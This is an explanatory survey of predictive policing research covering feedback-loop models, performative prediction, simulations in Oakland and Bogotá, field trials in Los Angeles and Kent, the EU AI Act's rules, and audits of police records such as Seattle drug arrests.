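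Suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If the urn holds equal numbers of both colours, the next new ball is black with probability 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. But as black balls accumulate, the officer visits B more often. When 90% of the balls are black, the next new ball is black with probability 90.8%. This probability is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100%. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of such models, adds that incidents from A never stop arriving, although their share of the record tends to zero.

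The proof does not establish how long this takes. Ignoring chance, an urn that started with 50 balls of each colour would hold about 7,200 balls when B's share reached 60%, and more than a trillion when it reached 90%. Over any period relevant to a police force, chance and the starting record would affect the share far more than a one-percentage-point gap in crime rates. The share moves faster if the crime rates are further apart, or if the system discards old incidents so that new ones count for more.

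Ensign and colleagues simulated a version with both of these features, using figures from Lum and Isaac's study of drug policing in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first area, although it had only 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug use. A third area, chosen at random, had just 7 recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 incidents of drug use a day. The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

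### Reports from the public

Most police files also contain crimes that residents report, and these arrive from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Let discovered incidents have weight w_d and reported incidents weight w_r, with the two weights adding up to 1. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. If A is the quieter area, its share of patrols settles at

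x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

where λ = r_A/(r_A + r_B) is A's share of the reports, and κ = w_r(r_A + r_B)/[w_d(d_B − d_A)] compares the total weight of reports with the weighted gap in discoveries. The larger κ is, the closer x comes to λ.

For the two busiest Oakland areas, the model sets both discovery and reporting rates at 2.82 a day for A and 3.69 for B. With equal weights, λ is 0.433 and κ is 7.48, so x is 0.401. B therefore ends up with 59.9% of patrols but has 56.7% of crime.

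One can check this by adding up a day's entries. In the busier area, reports contribute 0.5 × 3.69 = 1.845 entries and discoveries add 59.9% of that, for a total of 2.95. In the quieter area, reports contribute 1.41 and discoveries add 40.1% of that, for a total of 1.98. The busier area therefore supplies 59.9% of the new entries, the same as its share of patrols, so the patrol shares don't change.

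Including reports replaces the runaway feedback with an error of about three percentage points. The result depends heavily on the weights. If reports had a weight of only one tenth, the busier area would get 77.6% of patrols. The error is also larger when the areas differ more. With equal weights, the busiest area, when paired with the randomly chosen one, would get 65.9% of patrols instead of its true share of 61.0%.

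### Correcting for where police went

The urn model goes wrong because it counts incidents without adjusting for the number of visits. If police go to A nine days out of ten, they will find nine times as much crime there even if the areas are identical. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by drawing a second ball after each discovered crime and adding the incident to the urn only if that ball has the other area's colour.

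If A has a share x of the balls, a new red ball now enters with probability x × λ_A × (1 − x), and a new black ball enters with probability (1 − x) × λ_B × x, where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates in A and B. Both probabilities contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B regardless of where patrols have gone. The urn's proportions therefore converge to the true shares of crime.

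Survey statisticians have long used the same idea. When a survey is more likely to include some people than others, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each person's answer by one over their probability of inclusion. An incident from an area that police visit 90% of the time would count as 1.11, and one from an area they visit 10% of the time would count as 10. Discarding incidents has the same effect on average but loses data. With patrols split 90 to 10 and equal crime rates, only 18% of discovered incidents are kept. Neither method can help with an area that police never visit, because police discover no incidents there.

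Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on real software by simulating PredPol, a system that the Los Angeles police used. Like earthquake models, PredPol gives each area a background rate, and every recorded incident raises the predicted rate there by an amount that fades over time. In the simulation, the model retrained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the officer chose between two Oakland areas with probability proportional to their predicted rates. The correction filtered the new incidents, keeping each one with a probability equal to the other area's share of the predicted rates, and left PredPol itself unchanged.

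Without the filter, the share of patrols varied wildly across 300 simulated years and did not settle at the true share of crime. With the filter, it fluctuated noisily around the true share. Adding reported incidents did not remove the problem, but filtering discovered incidents appeared to. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) found similar loops with simple maps of past crime, so the loop doesn't depend on sophisticated software.

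### Equal crime, unequal recording

All of these results assume truthful recording. Runaway feedback can therefore occur without prejudiced officers or false entries, as long as the system determines where its own data come from.

But suppose the two areas have equal crime, and officers record twice as many incidents per visit in A as in B. This could happen because drug use takes place in the street in A but at home in B, or because officers overlook incidents in B that they would record in A. The corrected urn then receives red and black balls in the ratio two to one, so the share of patrols sent to A converges to two-thirds.

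| Crime and recording | A's true share of crime | A's patrols, uncorrected | A's patrols, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal crime, truthful records | 50% | Random | 50% |
| 11% in A and 10% in B, truthful records | 52.4% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Equal crime, A recorded at twice the rate | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

In the last row, the correction still helps because it prevents the recording difference from growing until A has every patrol. But two-thirds accurately estimates A's share of the incidents that officers would record if they visited both areas equally often. Measured against that share, the system has no capability error, and all the remaining error is target-specification error. No one can detect this error from the discoveries alone. Reports have the same weakness. If residents of A call the police twice as readily as residents of B, a system that used only reports would also settle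 at two-thirds, without any feedback from patrols.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that recorded rates do not follow true crime rates, in which case their remedies may fail.

### Patrols in proportion to crime

The true shares in the table are the right allocation only if patrols should be proportional to crime. Ensign and colleagues adopt this goal and briefly argue that if there were exactly enough officers to stop all crime, sending them in proportion to crime would stop all of it. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, treat proportional patrols as one of several ideas of fairness. They prefer to give everyone who commits a crime the same chance of arrest, whatever their district.

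Suppose two districts have 100 offenders each, but one has 1,000 residents and the other has 3,000. A police force has 40 officers, and each stops one resident at random in the district they are sent to. If the force allocates officers in proportion to the number of offenders, it sends 20 to each district, and an offender has a 2% chance of arrest in the smaller district and a 0.67% chance in the larger one. To equalise the chances at 1%, the force would have to send 10 officers to the smaller district and 30 to the larger. To make the most arrests, it would send all 40 to the smaller district, because one resident in ten there is an offender, compared with one in thirty in the larger district.

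The uncorrected urn ends up at the last of these policies. If a visit to B has an 11% chance of finding a crime and a visit to A has a 10% chance, a force that wants to discover as many crimes as possible should always go to B. The runaway is therefore a success for that force, though it would be a failure for one that wants its patrols to reflect crime. Someone has to choose between these goals, and data about crime cannot determine which to choose.

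Elzayn and colleagues also examine how a police force could learn the right allocation of officers when it sees only the offenders it catches. In one of their models, officers identify offenders perfectly, but if five officers make five arrests, the force learns only that there were at least five offenders. Any method that is certain to find a fair allocation, whatever the pattern of crime, must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn. If crime counts follow a known type of distribution, the force can avoid this by acting on its best current estimates. That approach converged quickly on Philadelphia's crime data for 2006 to 2016, but those data are police records, which the researchers treated as accurate counts of crime.

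### Stable and optimal predictions

This kind of feedback also occurs outside policing. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). In their framework, when an organisation acts on a model θ, the resulting data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model predicts those data.

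A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict the data it gives rise to any better. Retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on its own data:

stable: θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between the stable and optimal values with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + θX. The outcome's true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the feedback. Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ converges to the stable value μ/(1 − ε). Under squared-error loss, the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

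Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3. Without feedback, the outcome would have a probability of 60% when X is 1. The stable model predicts 64.3%, and acting on that prediction makes it correct. The optimal model predicts 75%, although the outcome then occurs only 67.5% of the time. It has a lower loss than the stable model because its exaggerated prediction pushes the outcome's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. An organisation that minimised performative loss could therefore widen a gap between two groups simply because a wide gap is easier to forecast.

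Suppose X marks two kinds of district and the outcome is a recorded offence. If the predictions change how people behave, as a bank's interest rate does, then 64.3% is the true probability of an offence. If they only change where officers look, people still offend at the old rate, and the stable model overstates the difference between the districts. Both cases produce the same records, loss and stable point, because the framework measures loss on recorded outcomes.

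Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. Stable and optimal models are close together if feedback is weak and the loss does not change too sharply with the data. With stronger feedback they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative loss of any model. Researchers often aim for stability anyway because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, a stable model is easier to find and usually requires only retraining.

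Sometimes there is no stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They prove that an organisation can still reach stability by choosing at random among the models that a *no-regret* learning algorithm has produced over time. Such an algorithm's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The result holds however people respond to the predictions.

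Farina and Perdomo say that such algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, but they use the term for loops in which the organisation has to keep changing its model. In the urn, sending every patrol to B is a stable point, because all new incidents then come from B, exactly as the model predicts, and retraining would change nothing.

### What retraining converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. He assumes the average outcome is αf* + βh, where h is the current prediction and f* is a *stable signal*, a part of the outcome the model cannot influence. On a video platform, f* might be the quality of a video and h its predicted viewing time, which determines how prominently the platform displays it. If training includes a penalty δ on large predictions, each new prediction is (αf* + βh)/(1 + δ).

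If α = 1 and β = 2, the prediction affects the outcome twice as strongly as the signal does. Without a penalty, an initial error doubles every round. With δ = 2, the error shrinks by a third each round, and the predictions converge to f*. In general, they converge to a multiple of f*, so their ranking is correct even if their values are wrong. Hardt uses the same reasoning to explain why language models can stay stable when they train partly on their own output.

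The stable signal is the part of the record that does not depend on the model, which may not be the part anyone cares about. If officers always record A at twice the rate of B, that ratio is also part of the stable signal, and retraining will recover it.

The mixed urn fits Hardt's description quite well. Reports are the stable signal and discoveries are the feedback, which is stronger in the busier area. Hardt shows that when the strength of feedback varies, retraining magnifies the signal by different amounts in different places, which is how an area with 56.7% of the crime receives 59.9% of the patrols. The discovery-only urn has no stable signal, because crime in an area that nobody patrols never enters the record.

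His theorems also require every kind of case to remain in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this condition can fail. If a speech-recognition product works badly for non-native speakers, they may stop using it, and later versions will then learn only from native speakers.

With selective labels, people remain in the data but some of their outcomes are missing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every loan applicant would repay. A feature x is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the rest, and the lender scores applicants by θx, where θ must lie between 0 and some maximum. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best choice would be θ = 0, which treats all applicants alike. But if the lender starts with any positive θ and lends only to people with positive scores,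 it sees outcomes only for the 10%, all of whom repay. Retraining then raises θ to its maximum, and the model gives the other 90% the lowest repayment probability it can. This happens even though the predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender set a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and train against roughly the worst case within that range. They prove that this keeps each retrained model within a certain distance of the one trained on complete data. The distance is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses. In simulated lending, the method did almost as well as retraining on every applicant's outcome. The method addresses only missing labels, so it does not correct wrong ones.

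*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a further risk for an organisation that checks its model only on the people it already observes. In the worst case, those people behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks more accurate in the organisation's checks as it becomes less accurate for the wider population.

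### When patrols change behaviour

In the urn model, the crime rate stays the same however many patrols an area receives. Police usually hope that patrols will reduce crime, and any reduction creates a second feedback that may work against the first. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates burglars who respond to police, who in turn respond to slightly outdated crime data. Patrols suppress one hotspot but arrive too late to stop another from forming elsewhere, so crime levels keep oscillating. Average crime was still lower than with fixed patrols, at about 1.03 on the model's scale compared with 1.2. An ideal policy that used complete, up-to-date information reached 0.92.

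*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) combines deterrence with data that come only from inspections, whereas the police in the previous model know about crime without having to discover it. An inspector monitors a setting that switches between low and high risk without any visible sign. Violations can occur only when the risk is high, so finding one proves that it is. Finding none makes high risk seem less likely, but only to the extent that the inspector was looking.

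A short-sighted inspector, who uses past data but inspects only when an inspection looks worthwhile in itself, does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. Once the setting seems safe, the inspector stops looking and cannot tell when it becomes dangerous again. The best policy always keeps up some inspections for the information they provide, even when they would not otherwise be worthwhile.

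These extra inspections also deter violations, because the inspector has a reason to keep looking and potential offenders therefore expect more inspections. But this works only as long as the inspector knows something they do not. If they can see the same inspection records, they can work out when inspections are likely and adjust their behaviour. The inspector's losses are then the same as if nobody had used the data.

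## Simulations and field trials of predictive policing

The feedback models take the true crime rates as given. To measure how far a forecasting system departs from those rates in a real city, researchers need an estimate of crime that does not come from the police. Neighbourhood-level estimates of this kind exist for few offences. Drug use is a partial exception, because people report it in health surveys.

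### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used survey data on drug use to test PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland. They started with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents resembling the city's real ones. According to an explainer from the American Mathematical Society, it included gender, age, race, household income and home location, drawn from the 2010 census. Lum and Isaac then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how likely a person with each profile was to use illegal drugs, and mapped the estimated number of users in each grid square.

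Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland and varied mainly with population density, but drug arrests were concentrated in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and poor. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police drug records to find which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Lum and Isaac did not report how well the forecasts matched later police records. But a more accurate forecast of those records would have done little to spread the patrols more evenly, so most of this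 disparity is target-specification error.

Another simulation modeled feedback by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between targeted and untargeted squares. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols uncovered more crime, not whether they do.

The estimates place drug users at home, and critics objected that people do not always take drugs there. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. This is a reasonable defence if the police want to find drug users, but a map of where users live is of little help if the intended target is street dealing.

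PredPol's supporters also objected to the Oakland study. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that the study involved no actual PredPol predictions. The company says it does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. It forecasts crimes such as burglary, which the police mostly learn about from victims. HRDAG replied that the Oakland data included drug incidents that led to no arrest, and that using crime reports instead would solve the problem only if the reports were representative of all crime.

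### Victim reports in Bogotá

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether victims' reports are good enough data for predictive policing. They used a Bogotá chamber of commerce survey of about 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts, which asked whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of respondents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported the crime.

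Differences of this size in reporting rates can reverse the ranking of two districts by crime. In Usaquén, 18% of people were victims and 13% of victims reported the crime, so about 2.3% of residents appear in police files as victims. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it, so 3.6% appear in the files. Usaquén has more crime per resident, but Kennedy appears from the files to have about one and a half times as much as Usaquén.

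Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime at the survey's rates, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its surveyed reporting rate. They fitted one model to all the crimes and another to the reported ones. Both models had the same general form as the process that generated the crimes, which kept capability error small. Each day, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime.

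The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained only on reported crimes predicted 20% of the true number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report crimes, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to qualify as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime counts gave similar results, so the error does not come from PredPol's kind of model. The error also occurred without a feedback loop, since patrols in this simulation had no effect on the records.

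The obvious correction, dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate, brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the truth but often chose the wrong squares within them. Dividing by Usaquén's rate of 0.13 multiplies the prediction for every square there by the same factor, even where victims, by chance, reported an unusually high or low share of crimes. A full correction would need a reporting rate for each square, which would mean surveying hundreds of small areas separately. Real surveys also usually record where victims live rather than where the crime happened.

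The errors did not consistently favour rich districts or poor ones. Reporting rates are low both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums and a rate of 17%. The pattern may differ in the United States, where research cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Forecasts based on crime reports could therefore lead police to send too many patrols to some Black neighbourhoods, even if no officer behaved differently there.

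Few cities have a survey as detailed as Bogotá's. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's crime records with those of similar areas to find unusual reporting patterns, but cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime. Many simulations do not account for differences in crime reporting. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that their Baltimore study treated recorded crimes as all crimes and applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood.

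### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

Simulations cannot show what officers do with a forecast. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the type of algorithm PredPol used with professional crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. Two of the seven authors co-founded PredPol, and five held stock in it.

In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, the algorithm and an analyst each selected 20 boxes per shift, 150 metres on a side, where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Each day, officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial ran between November 2011 and January 2013 and produced 510 usable days. The researchers also ran silent tests, in which nobody patrolled the boxes being tested. They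 did this in Kent, and in one Los Angeles division on days when officers had the other map.

| Place | Officers had the map | Reported crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Reported crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | No | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | No | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | No | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| All three Los Angeles divisions | Yes | 4.2% | 2.2% |

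This is good evidence that the algorithm predicted reported crime better than the analysts did, but the analysts were a fairly weak baseline. Where Mohler and colleagues made the comparison, the analysts did no better than a map that counted the past seven days' crimes, while the algorithm used a full year of data. Akpinar and colleagues report that researchers in Pittsburgh found that a moving average captured more crime on average than PredPol's type of model.

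The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker because Mohler and colleagues compared days with more and less patrol time, and officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare. Every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime across the division. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%. For the analysts' boxes, the reduction was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

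The trial randomly assigned officers the algorithm's or the analyst's map each day, but did not randomize how long they patrolled. Officers have less spare time on busy days, so more patrol time could be correlated with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody. Comparing algorithm days with analyst days avoids this problem and shows almost no difference in recorded crime. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the target crimes on the 62 algorithm days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that the trial was not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

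Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues summarise one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh that reported 34% less serious violent crime in temporary hot spots and 24% less in chronic ones. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) reported less property crime where marked cars patrolled, but the small grid squares made effects hard to detect. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe considered alternative trial designs and found that only one, which used larger patrol areas where property crime was more common, had an acceptable chance of detecting a real effect.

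### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm changed the racial and ethnic makeup of arrests. Two of the three authors were directors of PredPol, as the published version discloses. They compared the shares of arrests involving Black, Latino and white people on days with and without the algorithm and found no significant difference (p = 0.70, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 70% of the time). Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third.

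The pooled result does not show one uneven change, in the Southwest division. Arrests of white people there were a third lower on algorithm days (73) than on analyst days (110), with 117 days of each kind, while arrests of Black and Latino people were about 4% lower. With three divisions and three groups to compare, one gap of this size may well be due to chance, but the trial does not rule out a real effect in that division.

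Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326 across the three divisions, with the counts adjusted for unequal numbers of days. Arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32. The difference between groups was again not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests of white people, the test could have missed a substantial difference.

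Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. Dividing by reported crime is a fair way to check whether officers made more arrests than the reported crime would predict, but it cannot show whether officers were sent to the right places on the basis of those reports.

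The trial also did not count stops, searches or brief detentions. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and only 1.6% of these are arrests, according to figures cited by Brantingham and colleagues. They think it unlikely that other contacts rose without arrests rising too, but they had no data to check this.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, compared boxes that officers patrolled with similar boxes that they did not. In November 2019 a large US jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept computing the old boxes without showing them to anyone, and Jabri used these as a control group. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. They also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious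 violent crime, where arrests of white people fell, and in traffic arrests, where there was some evidence that arrests of Black people rose.

This working paper does not contradict the Los Angeles result. An analyst's boxes might widen the gap as much as the algorithm's do, and a trial comparing the two would then show no difference. Jabri's results also suggest that whether patrols raise or lower an area's future score depends on which offences the system counts.

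### Trials in which both arms use the same records

The algorithm and the analysts in Los Angeles both worked mainly from police crime reports, and the researchers scored both against the same reports. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims under-report all the crimes in the trial, and note that this affects both arms equally. The comparison is therefore fair, but it cannot show whether either map followed crime as a whole or only reported crime.

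Suppose areas A and B each have ten blocks and 100 burglaries, spread evenly. Residents report 60% of burglaries in A and 30% in B, and the police can patrol ten blocks. One map selects all ten blocks in A, and another selects five in each area. Both cover the sites of 100 burglaries, but the trial counts only reported burglaries, so it would credit the first map with 60 hits and the second with 45. Now suppose B has 150 burglaries. A map that selects all ten blocks in B would cover 50 more burglaries than one that selects all ten in A, but would be credited with 45 hits instead of 60.

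Something similar happens with arrests. Let s be the disparity that comes from the shared records and from how officers behave wherever they patrol. Let a be what the algorithm adds to it and h what the human analyst adds. The disparity is s + a on algorithm days and s + h on analyst days, so the trial estimates

(s + a) − (s + h) = a − h

and s cancels, however large it is. Brantingham and colleagues say as much when they note that their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests in Los Angeles are systematically biased.

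A trial could measure the shared error by using an outcome from outside police files, such as a survey asking residents about crimes they had not reported. It could also add a third arm with maps corrected for reporting rates, but would still need the survey to score them.

Defenders of predictive policing can accept all of this and still reply that police have to patrol somewhere. Without the software, an analyst would draw the map from the same records, and the Los Angeles trial found no significant sign that the software made arrests more unequal. Brantingham and colleagues also ask whether police would be negligent if they had accurate forecasts and ignored them for fear of bias. Lum and Isaac partly agree, saying that human analysts have often produced discriminatory policing from the same data. But they worry that software can make a biased strategy look scientific, whereas a police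 chief has to justify a decision.

There is also some evidence that police do not correct for differences in reporting rates on their own. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw how many crimes were reported in each of two fictitious neighbourhoods, could look up the share of crimes that residents reported in each, and earned money for guessing which had more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate has 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate has 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, and 41% of the time when it did not. More than a third never looked at the reporting rates, although doing so was free.

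González and colleagues then gave the captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates. On average the advice did not help, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also rejected the corrected advice. Replacing an analyst with software that uses raw reports may therefore do little additional harm. Software that corrects for reporting rates may not help much unless officers understand why its map differs from the one they expect.

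The defenders' reply is convincing when a police force is choosing between an analyst and an algorithm, but it does not settle whether either should use these records to direct patrols. Crime maps can also guide other responses. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis of crime and land use showed that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. If the records had exaggerated crime around some of those lots, residents there would have gained a park they needed less than others did, a much smaller harm than unnecessary police stops.

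### Forecasts that rarely matched any crime

Some systems predict poorly even when judged against the police's own records. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box on the map and a shift of about 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or below 0.5%, matched a later report of that type of crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

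The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) left out the 129 prediction boxes that officers had visited, because when police visit a box and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. Plainfield was the only one of 38 police departments to supply patrol data for a long enough period, and its officials said that they never used the software to direct patrols. Including the visited boxes made no significant difference to the results.

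The low accuracy is a capability error, since the journalists compared the predictions with reported crime. Unreported crime cannot explain it, because even if the police heard about only one crime in three, fewer than 1.5% of the predictions would have been right.

Most of the Plainfield predictions were bound to fail. Plainfield has about 54,000 people and received around 80 predictions a day, but people there never reported more than 22 crimes of any type in one day. Success per box was low in the Los Angeles trial too. In the silent test in Southwest, 46 crimes fell inside the algorithm's 4,680 boxes, about one per 100, compared with 0.4 per 100 for the analyst. The Plainfield study shows that an officer who followed the predictions would almost always have found nothing, but it does not show that the software was worse than an analyst would have been, because it did not include one.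 When the police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the software, the company warned that it might not work particularly well in places with little crime.

A system can be wrong about nearly every box and still be biased, sending officers to the same districts day after day. In an earlier investigation of the same company's predictions for 38 cities, The Markup found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

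### Use and legal status in 2026

PredPol, which almost sixty US cities used in 2015, became Geolitica in 2021 and was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management product called Resource Router. SoundThinking told The Markup that it planned to use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had not bought its crime-prediction code. In 2018, SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, a competing crime-prediction product. Forecasting has become one feature of broader software for managing patrols, which makes it harder for outsiders to see where police use it.

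Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Act also permits systems that predict an individual's offending without relying solely on profiling, but classes them as high-risk.

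The Act addresses feedback loops in Article 15, which requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and PubAffairs Bruxelles lists law enforcement among the uses that the delay covers. The ban in Article 5 still applies.

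Both the ban and the high-risk category mainly cover predictions about people. A map of risky blocks, such as PredPol produced, generally falls outside the ban, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses does not mention it. The duty to control feedback may therefore not apply to the systems whose feedback researchers have studied most. That duty also would not have prevented the error in Bogotá, which arose without any feedback. Article 10 comes closer to addressing that error, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about what their data measure, but it also does not apply until December 2027.

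## Audits of police and court records

To measure the errors in police records that the Los Angeles trial could not detect, researchers need a *benchmark*, an estimate of the same conduct from outside the agency. Suppose groups A and B commit o_A and o_B offences, and police record shares c_A and c_B of them. The ratio of recorded offences is then

(c_A/c_B) × (o_A/o_B)

which mixes recording with offending. Dividing it by a benchmark estimate of o_A/o_B leaves c_A/c_B, the part due to recording.

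The benchmark can miss most offences and still give the correct ratio, as long as it misses the same share in each group. If it captures shares m_A and m_B of the offences in groups A and B, the researcher gets (c_A/c_B) ÷ (m_A/m_B) instead of c_A/c_B, so unequal coverage can create an apparent disparity or hide a real one. Disputes over audits of police records are therefore often about the benchmark.

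### Drug dealing in Seattle

Between January 1999 and April 2001, Seattle police made 2,146 arrests for delivering heroin, cocaine, methamphetamine or ecstasy in drug operations such as undercover purchases and warrant searches. Black people made up 64% of those arrested and about 8% of the city's residents.

Beckett (2004), in *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, compared these arrests with drug users' reports. Over two weeks in April 2002, surveyors at five needle exchanges asked clients which drugs they had obtained in Seattle and the suppliers' race. The 553 people in her analysis described 909 deliveries. For heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine combined, 14.5% of the suppliers were Black and 51% were white, but 18% of the people police arrested were white.

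Most of the gap comes from the police's focus on crack cocaine. About three-quarters of the arrests involved crack, although Beckett estimated that crack accounted for only a third of outdoor drug sales. Without those arrests, the Black share of arrestees falls from 64% to 17%. Some disparity remains for heroin, where 7% of suppliers but 16% of arrestees were Black.

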